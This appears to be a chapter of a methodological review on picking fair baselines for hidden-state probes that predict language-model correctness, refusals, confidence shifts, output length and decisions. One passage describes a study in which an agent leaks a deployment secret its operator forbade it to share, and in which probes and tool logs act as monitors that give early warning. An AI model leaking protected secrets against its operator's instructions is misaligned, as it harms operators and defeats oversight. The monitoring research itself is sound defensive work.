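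Another way to test whether a probe relies on words is to choose test cases where the wording is misleading. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes in *Structured but Silent* to predict what a user's request would require of an AI agent. The probes predict three labels, which are whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs more than a simple lookup, and whether it changes anything in the world, as a booking does. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right.

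| Predictor | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| TF-IDF on words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| TF-IDF with character sequences added | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embedding | 84.1% | 37.3% |

One of the misleading requests gives the number of cables in a report titled "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The title suggests that answering requires a check of live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. On such cases, the probes' lead over the best text baseline grows from 6.5–8.8 points to 20–24 points. The probes must therefore use more than the word cues that the baselines depend on. Those cues still affect the probes, however, since they lose about a third of their accuracy on these cases.

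The way Choo and colleagues selected misleading requests may have increased the probes' lead on them. GPT-5 wrote the candidates, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them independently as part of the screening. This process probably favoured requests that language models interpret correctly, which gave probes on language models an advantage over word counts. The labels also follow from the wording of the request alone, so the probes' lead shows only that the hidden state makes the labels easier to extract.

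A language model fine-tuned on the prompts would probably extract more from the text than these baselines do, but none of these studies trained one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* acknowledges that its hand-made features probably understate what a general text classifier could do. The fine-tuned model should be a different network from the one under study. Otherwise its predictions would rely on versions of the hidden states that the baseline is supposed to exclude, making it an upper reference point rather than a baseline.

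Fine-tuning also needs many labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had more than 48,000 TriviaQA questions to work with after choosing their layers, which should be enough, but fine-tuning on a few hundred examples would risk overfitting. With so few, a researcher could instead fit the same linear probe to the hidden states of another model of similar size, given the same prompts. If that probe predicts the first model's errors equally well, the signal probably reflects the questions rather than the first model's particular abilities.

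### Why refusals looked easier to predict than correctness

The confabulation study shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of baselines. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of its 784 factual questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined to answer the other 147. The paper calls the wrong answers confabulations. One probe predicts whether the answer will be correct. Another looks only at the questions the model failed and predicts whether it will refuse or confabulate. Their accuracies were:

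| Predictor | Correct or not | Refusal or confabulation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| TF-IDF | 76.7% | 82.0% |
| Eight simple prompt features | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, plus subject area | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| The same, plus subject area and annotator's category | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Probe | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Lead over the best baseline | 2.4 points | 7.4 points |

On questions from before the training cutoff, the correctness probe led by 3.0 points. The paper attributes the contrast to what the labels describe. The model's computation determines whether it refuses, so the late hidden state must encode the refusal. Correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, and the model need not represent that relation.

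Much of the contrast comes from the annotator's category, which helps predict correctness but not refusals. Against TF-IDF alone, the probes lead by 5.7 points for correctness and 7.4 for refusals, a much smaller contrast.

The grading matters even more. Qwen3-1.7B marked its own answers in the main analysis. When Google's Deep Research tool marked them again, more strictly and with access to web search, the order reversed. The lead over TF-IDF rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness and fell from 7.7 to 3.9 for refusals. (The starting figures differ slightly from those above because the paper refitted TF-IDF for this check.)

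Correctness is easier to read in some models than in others. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correctness probe beat the best text baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and by 21.3 on TriviaQA. Part of each lead came from detecting refusals, which counted as incorrect, but without refusals the leads were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. The paper suggests that these leads come from a stage of Llama's training that taught the model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. As the paper argues, a model need not represent whether it will be correct, but some models evidently do.

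The other half of the explanation suggests predicting refusals from the first next-token distribution, a baseline that the study did not run. If the late hidden state determines whether the model refuses, this distribution should reveal it too. Qwen3-1.7B's refusals nearly always begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". In a sample of 30 refusals, all 30 opened with a typical refusal word, compared with 3 of 30 wrong answers. Because the model decodes greedily, the distribution determines that opening token.

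A rule that predicts a refusal whenever the most likely first token is a refusal word could be more accurate than the probe. All 147 refusals are on questions about events after the training cutoff, which also drew 246 wrong answers. If the rates in the sample hold, the rule would correctly classify all the refusals and about 221 of the wrong answers. Its accuracy would be roughly 94%, compared with the probe's 87.0% on the same questions. With samples of 30, the true figure could be well below 94%. If a quarter of the wrong answers opened with a refusal word, for example, it would be 84%. The rule is still a strong baseline, and the probe seems to rely on much the same signal, since the ten tokens that its direction favours most are all forms of "as".

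Entropy might not predict refusals well. The model's refusals are fluent and confident, so the first-token distribution could be just as concentrated before a refusal as before a confabulation. The probability of the refusal words would be a better feature. The 7.4-point lead shows that the hidden state predicts refusals better than these text classifiers do, but until someone tests that feature, we won't know whether the hidden state adds anything to the model's output scores.

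### A probe against eight comparators

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, included a baseline built on next-token entropy, which performed almost as well as their probe. They studied whether irrelevant details in physics problems affect a model's confidence. One problem was to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, with the area of the laboratory floor given as an irrelevant detail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer, 36 J, whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 from the smallest floor to the largest, so its probability fell by almost two thirds.

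Each problem comes as a family of four prompts that differ only in the irrelevant detail, and a computer algebra program certifies that the detail cannot change the answer. Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if

max over j of [log p(y\* | x₀) − log p(y\* | xⱼ)] ≥ 0.5

where y\* is the certified answer, x₀ is the first prompt and xⱼ is one of the other three. The probe had to pick out the 70 sensitive families among 135. It read the layer-18 state at the last prompt token, averaged over the family's four prompts, and the researchers tested it on each family after training on all the others.

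| Predictor | Information it uses | Available before the output? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, without training | not stated | unclear | 0.480 |
| Self-consistency | several sampled answers | no | 0.537 |
| Chain-of-thought classifier | generated reasoning | no | 0.599 |
| Answer-and-rationale classifier | generated answer and explanation | no | 0.646 |
| TF-IDF | words of the prompt | yes | 0.651 |
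| Two-query check | outputs for two of the prompts | no | 0.668 |
| Nine combined features | entropy, prompt counts, the certified answer and its equation | only with the answer key | 0.705 |
| Fitted entropy | next-token distribution | yes | 0.727 |
| Probe, one prompt | hidden state | yes | 0.747 |
| Probe, four prompts | four hidden states | yes, with all four prompts | 0.760 |

Of the eight comparators, only TF-IDF and the fitted entropy are clearly limited to information a monitor would have before the output. Four others use text that the model generates. The probe outperforms these four even though they have more information, but that may be because they use it poorly. With 135 families, a classifier has little chance to learn which patterns in a chain of reasoning matter.

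The combined model's nine features include the certified answer's mean log-probability, the answer's size, and the length of the equation that produces it. A deployed monitor would have none of these three, and the researchers computed the label itself from the certified answer's log-probability. Despite this advantage, the combined model scores below entropy alone, which is one of its features, probably because the model overfits.

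The most important comparison is therefore with the fitted entropy baseline, a classifier that takes the entropy of the next-token distribution as input and is trained on the same labels as the probe. The probe scores 0.033 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141 when both predictors are evaluated on the same resampled families. The data are compatible with either a useful advantage or a modest disadvantage for the probe. The probe's score is also the best from 28 layers, and the interval does not account for that selection.

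Other measures give mixed results. The probe's probabilities have a slightly lower mean squared error than entropy's, 0.204 against 0.214. But when each predictor flags 10% of the stable families, the probe misses 71% of the sensitive ones and entropy misses 64%. If TF-IDF had been the only baseline, the probe would have led by 0.11, and the hidden state would have looked far more valuable. Mishra and colleagues recommend a fitted uncertainty baseline as the default.

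The headline probe averages over four prompts, but a monitor that sees a user's question once has only one, so the relevant score is 0.747. Mishra and colleagues do not state whether the entropy baseline also averages over four prompts. If it uses only one, the single-prompt probe leads it by 0.020. A monitor with all four prompts could measure how far the first next-token distribution shifts between them. That shift is close to what the label measures, and it would be a natural baseline for the headline probe.

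A category baseline helps explain another of the paper's results. On 15 families built after training, a fixed version of the probe reached an AUROC of 0.820. Five of these families contain a distractor in the same units as the answer, and two of the five are sensitive. The other ten restate a quantity in different units, and eight of the ten are sensitive. A predictor that uses only this difference would rank the unit-conversion families higher. Of the 50 pairs of a sensitive and a stable family, it would order 24 correctly and 4 incorrectly and tie on 22, for an AUROC of 0.70. Mishra and colleagues point out that within the two groups, the probe's AUROC was only 0.667 and 0.688. Much of the 0.820 therefore comes from telling the two kinds of problem apart.

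### The ceiling set by random sampling

If a model samples its answers at random, the same prompt may succeed on one run and fail on the next. No features available before the output can predict which run will succeed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this limit by using greedy decoding.

Suppose that half the prompts are easy and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are hard and succeed 20% of the time. The best possible predictor identifies every easy prompt and scores it above every hard one. Among 100 prompts, the 50 easy ones produce 40 successes and 10 failures on average, and the 50 hard ones produce 10 successes and 40 failures. A randomly chosen success therefore comes from an easy prompt with probability 0.8, and a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.2. AUROC compares one with the other, giving half credit for ties:

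| Success comes from | Failure comes from | Probability | Credit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy prompt | hard prompt | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| easy prompt | easy prompt | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | ½ | 0.08 |
| hard prompt | hard prompt | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | ½ | 0.08 |
| hard prompt | easy prompt | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.80. No pre-output predictor can have a higher expected AUROC on these prompts, whether it uses the text, the logits or the hidden state, although it may score higher by chance on a small test set. If a baseline scores 0.74 and a probe 0.78, the probe's gain of 0.04 is two thirds of the 0.06 that was attainable, though a much smaller share of the 0.26 between the baseline and a perfect score.

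For any set of prompts with success rates pᵢ, the ceiling is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) c(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

where both sums run over all pairs of prompts i and j, and c is 1 if pᵢ is larger than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ceiling is 0.83.

Majority voting raises the ceiling because it makes outcomes less random. In the example, suppose that a prompt now counts as a success if at least three of five sampled answers are correct. Easy prompts then succeed 94% of the time and hard ones 6%, and the ceiling rises from 0.80 to 0.94. Greedy decoding removes this limit. Lugoloobi and colleagues found greedy answers easier to predict than majority votes in only one of the three models they compared. This doesn't support their suggestion that greedy answers were generally easier for their probes to predict because the limit was gone. The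 limit applies to the best possible predictor, and most probes fall short of it for other reasons.

Estimating the ceiling requires several answers per prompt, and with too few the estimate is too high. Suppose every prompt has a true success rate of one half. Nothing can then predict which runs will succeed, so the ceiling is 0.5. But with five samples per prompt, the observed rates differ by chance, and putting them into the formula gives about 0.75. One remedy is to rank the prompts by their success rates in half of the samples and compute the AUROC on the other half. This estimate tends to be too low because the ranking is noisy.

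The probe and the baseline can also predict each prompt's success rate instead of a single outcome. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this for the competition problems, with 50 samples per prompt for the smaller models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. The rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates was 0.40 to 0.64 for the probes and 0.25 to 0.47 for TF-IDF. The probe's correlation was higher for every model, by 0.15 to 0.19.

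## Choosing baselines for a probe read partway through the output

The matched baseline for a probe read at the fiftieth token of an answer uses the prompt, the first fifty tokens and the probabilities the model assigned to those tokens.

The researcher also has to decide where to cut the output. If the text before the cut already states the answer, the probe may only be checking that answer. If the position of the cut depends on whether the answer is correct, where the text ends can reveal the label, regardless of its content.

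### Placing the cut

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found both problems in earlier versions of the study and fixed them in the November 2026 version. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times on each token. Kirin averages the hidden states at three layers, on all four loops, over the text before the cut. A logistic regression on these averages predicts whether the answer will be correct.

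The main task consists of synthetic logic questions in which the model must decide from some facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model is instructed to finish with a line that begins "FINAL ANSWER:", and the early test cut the text just before that line. On 680 questions, adding the hidden states to features such as text length and token probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.652 to 0.763.

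Models often state their conclusion while reasoning and then repeat it on the final line. Kirin audited 1,557 parseable answers and found that 871 (56%) stated the correct conclusion before the cut. Kirin has withdrawn its earlier description of the test as "strictly pre-answer". In other cases the cut came too early because the model wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER:" template before reasoning.

On the GSM8K mathematics problems, where the text was cut depended on the label. To keep the correct number out of the text, Kirin had cut it at the final-answer marker or at the first appearance of that number, whichever came first. A solution that never reaches the correct number is therefore always cut at its marker. Suppose one solution reaches the correct number at token 120 and another, with a wrong result, reaches its marker at token 145. The first text is shorter and breaks off in the middle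 of a calculation, so a predictor could learn to recognise correct solutions by how they end. This affects the baseline too, because one of its features was the number of tokens before the cut.

The GSM8K labels were also faulty because many answers marked wrong were unfinished. With a limit of 224 generated tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, compared with 94.2% of parseable answers when the limit was 448.

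For the repaired test, Kirin generated responses to 599 new logic questions and cut them all at the same token. Kirin chose the cut without using labels, taking the longest of several candidate lengths at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer, which was 48 tokens. A program then removed any response that stated its answer within those tokens, in phrases such as "the answer is C". Kirin finalized the program and all thresholds before generating the data, and read 20 of the shortened texts to check that none contained an answer. The program still missed one answer format, which occurred in 15 responses, but excluding these slightly increased the probe's lead.

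A fixed cut also gives every text the same number of generated tokens, so a predictor can't use length to infer the label. However, the test still depends on later output, because it excludes the answers that never became parseable, about 23% of the total. A monitor at token 48 wouldn't yet have the information needed to exclude them.

### What the first 48 tokens reveal

The repaired test has 412 held-out answers, of which 45 are incorrect. The AUROCs were:

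| Predictor | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | mean and lowest log-probability of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | prompt and 48 tokens | 0.552 |
| TF-IDF | prompt and 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Proof depth and prompt length | the question | 0.686 |
| Probe | hidden states up to token 48 | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | prompt and 48 tokens | 0.770 |

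The probe outperforms token confidence by 0.243, with a 95% interval from 0.129 to 0.365. But token confidence is barely better than chance, so it is an easy baseline to beat. DeBERTa, a pretrained language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same labels, uses only the text and does about as well as the probe.

Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a strong baseline. The Qwen model has more parameters than DeBERTa but did worse than TF-IDF. DeBERTa's score also depends on how the answers are labeled. The model being probed sometimes keeps writing after it has answered, and the original labels used its last answer. When Kirin used the first answer instead, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777. That version has only 29 incorrect answers, and Kirin trained each text model with a single random seed, so neither result settles whether DeBERTa or the probe is better. This uncertainty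 is a good reason to train more than one text baseline and to repeat the training with different seeds.

Proof depth, the number of rule applications a question requires, is also a strong predictor. Together with prompt length it reaches 0.686, although neither feature depends on anything the model wrote. When both are added to token confidence, the hidden states improve prediction by 0.073, but the interval, from −0.014 to 0.162, includes zero. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, then tested difficulty again on new questions with a plan fixed in advance.

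### Separating the answer from the question

The second set has 1,164 questions from the two hardest levels of the task. Its baseline combines token confidence with six properties of the question: prompt length, proof depth, the number of variables, the number of facts, the number of rules, and which option is correct.

Kirin gave the baseline the correct option as a feature, which no deployed monitor would have, because the hidden states contain it even when the model goes on to choose another. On the first set, Kirin trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose and applied it to 155 answers that turned out wrong. The probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. Including the correct option makes the baseline stricter than a matched one.

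| Baseline on the second set | Baseline alone | With hidden states | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | +0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | +0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| The same, plus the state at the last prompt token | 0.709 | 0.758 | +0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

Adding question features to the baseline reduces the gain by about two thirds. This figure is approximate because the method of combining features also changed after the first row. The hidden states alone score 0.683, almost the same as the baseline with question features.

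The last row includes a hidden state, so it is not a matched baseline. It tests whether the states from the first 48 tokens add anything to what a probe could read before the output, and they seem to add a little. But only 59 of the 735 test answers are incorrect, and the results depend on how the software divides the questions for cross-validation. The interval for the middle row excluded zero in 16 of 31 divisions.

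A within-question comparison removes question difficulty as a factor. It pairs a correct and an incorrect sampled answer to the same question and checks which gets the higher score. The wording, proof depth and correct option are the same for both answers, so a predictor given only the question always produces a tie, which gives it 50% accuracy. However, only questions with both correct and incorrect sampled answers can contribute. Kirin's held-out data contain 73 such pairs, from 43 questions.

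| Predictor | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 52% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 72% |
| Probe | 74% |
| TF-IDF | 75% |

The probe's interval runs from 64% to 83%, so difficulty can't fully explain its success. But a simple word-based classifier does just as well on the same 48 tokens.

A later check suggests that these predictors use the opening tokens to detect whether the model will settle on an answer quickly, and on this task quick answers are more often wrong. In 78% of the 237 mixed pairs in the second set, the incorrect answer came earlier in the output than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. Always choosing the later answer would rank 78% of all the pairs correctly, but this rule can only be applied once both answers have appeared.

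The results support a narrower claim than the original one. On the logic task, the first 48 tokens help predict whether this model's answer will be correct, even when comparing two answers to the same question. There is only weak evidence that the hidden states add information beyond the visible text. On the second set, adding the hidden states to a text classifier with the question features raised its score by 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050. On the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa within questions by 0.096 when Kirin scored all pairs by cross-validation, but there was no clear difference on the 57 held-out pairs.

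The within-question result also hasn't carried over to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs correctly on a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Both intervals include 50%, but they are also consistent with a modest effect.

### When the text baseline stops at the prompt

Kirin's text classifiers were informative because they read the same tokens as the probe. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, compare a probe read after reasoning with a classifier that never received the reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and had it decide, after some reasoning, whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Their probes predict the model's decision:

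| Predictor | Text it can depend on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | conversation | 0.631 |
| Probe before reasoning | conversation | 0.664 |
| Probe after reasoning | conversation and reasoning | 0.976 |

Before reasoning, the two predictors have the same text, and the probe's lead of 0.033 is no larger than the variation between data splits. After reasoning, the probe leads by 0.345. That comparison supports Mendi and Bent's conclusion that the decision becomes much easier to predict during the reasoning. It doesn't show that the hidden state contains information missing from the reasoning text. By the end, the model may have written that the assistant should stay silent, and a classifier given the last sentence might do as well as the probe.

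Mendi and Bent recognise this risk in another experiment, which probes for the model's reason for speaking. They warn that a state read after the reasoning may just reflect the explanation the model has written. For the decision itself, the model's output probabilities would be another demanding baseline. The token that announces the decision comes almost immediately after the state is read, and Mendi and Bent report that its probability is close to one.

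They also probed the model a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its reasoning. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as the classifier of the conversation alone. The mismatch strengthens the finding here, because the probe had up to three quarters of the reasoning and still didn't clearly outperform a baseline that had none of it. With only 196 examples, though, a probe on thousands of numbers could easily miss a weak signal that a classifier of the reasoning so far might have detected.

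Reading a probe at a set fraction of the reasoning, such as halfway, raises another problem because that point can't be located until the model has finished. If the halfway state encodes that it is at about token 200, the probe can use this to predict that the whole reasoning has about 400 tokens. The baseline should therefore include the token position.

A baseline that uses the reasoning text comes much closer to matching the probe's performance. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. The probe, a small transformer, reads hidden states from successive steps of the reasoning and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. The baseline is an ensemble of decision trees that uses eleven features of the reasoning text, such as how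 often the model checks its work or backtracks, and where the answer appears.

The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the baseline. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that the probe would need to lead by 0.05 to count as using information from the hidden states. Its lead was reliable but just under 0.04. The baseline's eleven hand-made features probably miss much of what a full text classifier could use, so the probe's lead over a fair baseline may be even smaller.

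An alignment error favored the baseline. For about half of the reasoning traces, the state stored for the final step came from an earlier step, so the baseline could use text that the probe could not. Correcting the positions might increase the probe's lead. A researcher can catch this kind of error by printing the last few tokens before each stored position and comparing them with the end of the baseline's text.

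### Countdown and position baselines

Position in the output can predict a label without any help from the words. This is most obvious when the label is the number of tokens still to come, as in the study by Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*. If an answer has T tokens in total, the target at token t is

rₜ = T − t

Merzouk and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict rₜ, the number of tokens left to write, from the hidden state at every token. One baseline always predicts the median. The other, a countdown, estimates the total output length from the hidden state at the last prompt token, then subtracts one for each token written, stopping at zero. If the estimate is 100 tokens and the model has written 30, the countdown predicts 70.

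The table gives the mean error in tokens for four of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions, and in the counting task the model counts up to a given number.

| Model and dataset | Median | Countdown | Per-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, MMLU-Pro | 184.8 | 127.2 | 133.5 |
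| Mistral-7B, counting | 197.5 | 137.8 | 69.5 |

For Llama on GSM8K, the probe's error is 34 tokens lower than the median's, and the countdown's is 26 tokens lower. The states read during the answer account for the remaining 7 or 8 tokens. The probe beats the median in all 20 combinations. It beats the countdown by more than a token in 13, comes within a token of it in 2, and loses by more than a token in 5.

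The countdown starts from a hidden state, so it is not a matched baseline. Comparing a probe with it measures what later states add to the state at the end of the prompt. A baseline without hidden states would have to take its starting estimate from the text. Merzouk and colleagues tested such an estimate for Llama on GSM8K, using a regression on prompt length and TF-IDF features. The regression cut the error in predicting total length from 58.7 tokens to 50.5, while the prompt-end probe cut it to 42.3. The prompt's text therefore gives about half of that probe's improvement. They did not run a countdown from the text-based estimate.

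The countdown also predicts zero for every remaining token once an answer runs past its estimated length. A better position baseline would predict the median number of tokens left in the training answers that reached token t. A regression could combine this number with the starting estimate and the words written so far. If the probe beat that regression, it would be better evidence that the hidden state tracks the remaining length.

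Position can be a strong baseline for less obvious targets too. Subhnil and colleagues tried to find the step at which a failed attempt at a problem became unrecoverable. They had the model continue from many points in its reasoning, usually 8 or 16 times each, and marked the first step after which the success rate never rose above 10%. These steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the reasoning for the smaller model.

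The baseline picks the step at a fixed fraction of the reasoning's length, fitted on other problems. On 2,289 held-out failures, its pick was within two steps of the marked step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to find the marked step scored 46.3% on average and did not beat the baseline in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the baseline by 2.6 points with one version of the training loss but gave no clear lead with the other. The probes may have found a little information beyond length, although labels based on so few continuations are noisy. Both methods need the finished reasoning, so neither could warn of a failure while the model is still writing.

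When the label changes along the output, researchers can also test whether the probe relies on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* inserts a state from a chain of reasoning into a second run, in which the model answers the same question directly. The state's label is positive if the second run gives the correct answer. Early states in the chain have positive labels more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the chain a state is.

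The paper trains two kinds of control probe on altered labels. The first kind uses one random label per position, the same for all questions, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The second kind uses the real labels, shuffled among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but removes the labels' link to the question and the content of the state.

| Model | Real labels | Random label for each position | Labels shuffled within position |
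|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

These are average AUROCs over 25 tasks. With shuffled labels, the probes do only slightly better than chance, so differences in success rate between positions explain little of the real probes' performance. A lookup table of success rates by position would be a more direct baseline, because it wouldn't have to infer the position from the state.

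The shuffling also breaks the link between labels and questions, so this control doesn't rule out question difficulty as an explanation. If nearly all states from an easy question succeed and nearly all from a hard one fail, the real probe can benefit from telling the questions apart, but the control probe cannot. Comparing successful and failed states from the same question at similar positions would rule out both difficulty and position.

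### Event flags

A probe can also seem to read an internal estimate of length when it is only responding to a word in the text. Merzouk and colleagues found that their probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which usually signals that the model is about to reconsider. At comparable positions without that word, the estimate fell by about one token. The model might be updating an internal estimate of how much it will write. But they acknowledge that the probe might equally have learned to add a fixed amount whenever the state represents the word "Wait". A suitable baseline is therefore a countdown that adds 73 tokens at each "Wait". To beat it, the probe would have to distinguish the uses of "Wait" that precede long revisions from those that don't.

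Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, used flags of this kind as baselines for a probe on AI agents. In each simulated episode, one agent holds a secret, such as a deployment token, that its operator has told it never to share, and another agent asks for it over as many as 20 rounds. Each time the first agent is about to act, the probe reads the last input token and predicts whether that action will leak the secret. By then the agent has often written several replies, so the probe has information about the episode so far.

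Raghav scored only actions after the agent first opened the file with the secret. An agent that hasn't opened the file can't leak its contents, and a probe can perfectly separate actions before the file is opened from actions after. Including the earlier actions would have added many easy negatives and raised the probe's score.

Raghav then compared each leaking action only with non-leaking actions from the same scenario and round. This works like Kirin's within-question test, in that a predictor that knows only the scenario and the round gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Restricting the comparison this way matters because leaks tend to come in early rounds.

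Even within these groups, a flag for whether the agent had just read the protected file predicted leaks well, but the probe did better on both models. The probe's score also changed little when Raghav removed actions that followed a promise to share the secret. For the same reason, Kirin searched for answers stated before the cut.

A text classifier trained on TF-IDF features of the latest message came closer to the probe. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 and the classifier had 0.96, a difference within the noise. On the development episodes, the probe's AUROC was about 0.04 higher on both models.

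Raghav also asked whether the probe could predict a leak one action earlier. Its AUROC on the development episodes dropped from 0.96 to 0.75 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.91 to 0.62 for gpt-oss-20b. The gpt-oss-20b agent usually reads the protected file just before it leaks the secret. The file-read flag predicted the leak about as well as the probe, so an overseer could get that earlier warning from the agent's tool log.

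## Choosing baselines for a probe read after the output

A probe on the last token of an answer can draw on the finished answer as well as the prompt, so a matched baseline may use both. Four kinds of feature matter most:

| Feature | How it can predict an error |
|---|---|
| Answer text | The answer hedges, or names the wrong kind of thing. |
| Length and format | The answer breaks off, or never reaches a conclusion. |
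| Token log-probabilities | The model gave its own words a low probability. |
| Logit margin | The model only narrowly preferred its answer to the alternative. |

Researchers also need to decide which token counts as "after the answer". *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes the final token of the answer as the most common choice. It also probes the last token of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The hidden state at "Hartford" cannot reflect the words that follow, so the baseline should also use only the text up to and including "Hartford".

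### A model that always answers YES

In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, the labels follow from the logic and the model must answer in one word, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so the text, length and format of its answers had no predictive value, and the logit margin was the only output signal left.

To test generalisation, the researchers trained each probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated the experiment on larger models:

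| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin's AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

The probe's lead over the margin nearly disappears as the models grow, partly because the margin has little room left to improve. At 8B, the margin is only 0.020 short of a perfect score. The probe makes up about 40% of that shortfall, compared with about two thirds of the shortfall at 0.6B.

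The probed position also changes between columns. The 0.6B probe reads the answer token, while the others read the last input token, where the model computes the margin. The answer token is always YES at 0.6B, so it adds no information, but the network gets one more round of computation. This probably matters little, since the small model's probes level off at about 0.95 to 0.96 in a plot that covers both positions.

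The 8B model's free responses are less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 responses contain neither YES nor NO. A researcher who used free-response accuracy as the baseline would therefore mistake a formatting problem for hidden knowledge.

### From the final state to the margin to the answer

On a forced choice, the model's answer depends on a single number. If h_L is the rescaled final-layer state at the last input token, the margin is

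m = u · h_L

where u is the row of the output matrix for YES minus the row for NO. The model answers YES if m is positive and NO if it is negative. The computation thus goes from thousands of numbers to one number, and then to one of two words. Each step can lose information about the label but cannot add any.

Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.0 and 3.5, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.5 and 2.0. The margin ranks both valid conclusions above both invalid ones, but the model answers YES to all four because every margin is above zero. A threshold of 3.0 would classify all four correctly.

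This is close to what happened at 0.6B, where the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold of about 2.93 on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid.

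When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe allows three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | ranks well | ranks well | a better threshold |
| Misalignment | near chance | ranks well | reading the hidden state |
| Absence | poor | about as poor | nothing that a linear probe can find |

The 0.6B model mainly has the first problem, with a little of the second. With four worked examples in the prompt, its average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to 82%. The margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after), so the examples seem to have mostly shifted the threshold, which supports this diagnosis. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90%, which a better threshold alone could not do.

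The chain doesn't guarantee that a probe will beat the margin. The inequality applies to the best possible predictor from the final state, but the 0.6B probe is a linear classifier on layer 18, so it could have missed information that the margin contains.

A margin can also rank examples in reverse. In another experiment, the model had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one ordering of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, an almost perfect reversal. A probe would appear to beat this baseline by more than 0.9, but flipping the sign of the margin raises the baseline to 0.97. Researchers should therefore fit the margin to the training labels, even though it is only one number.

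### Checking whether the probe needs the premises

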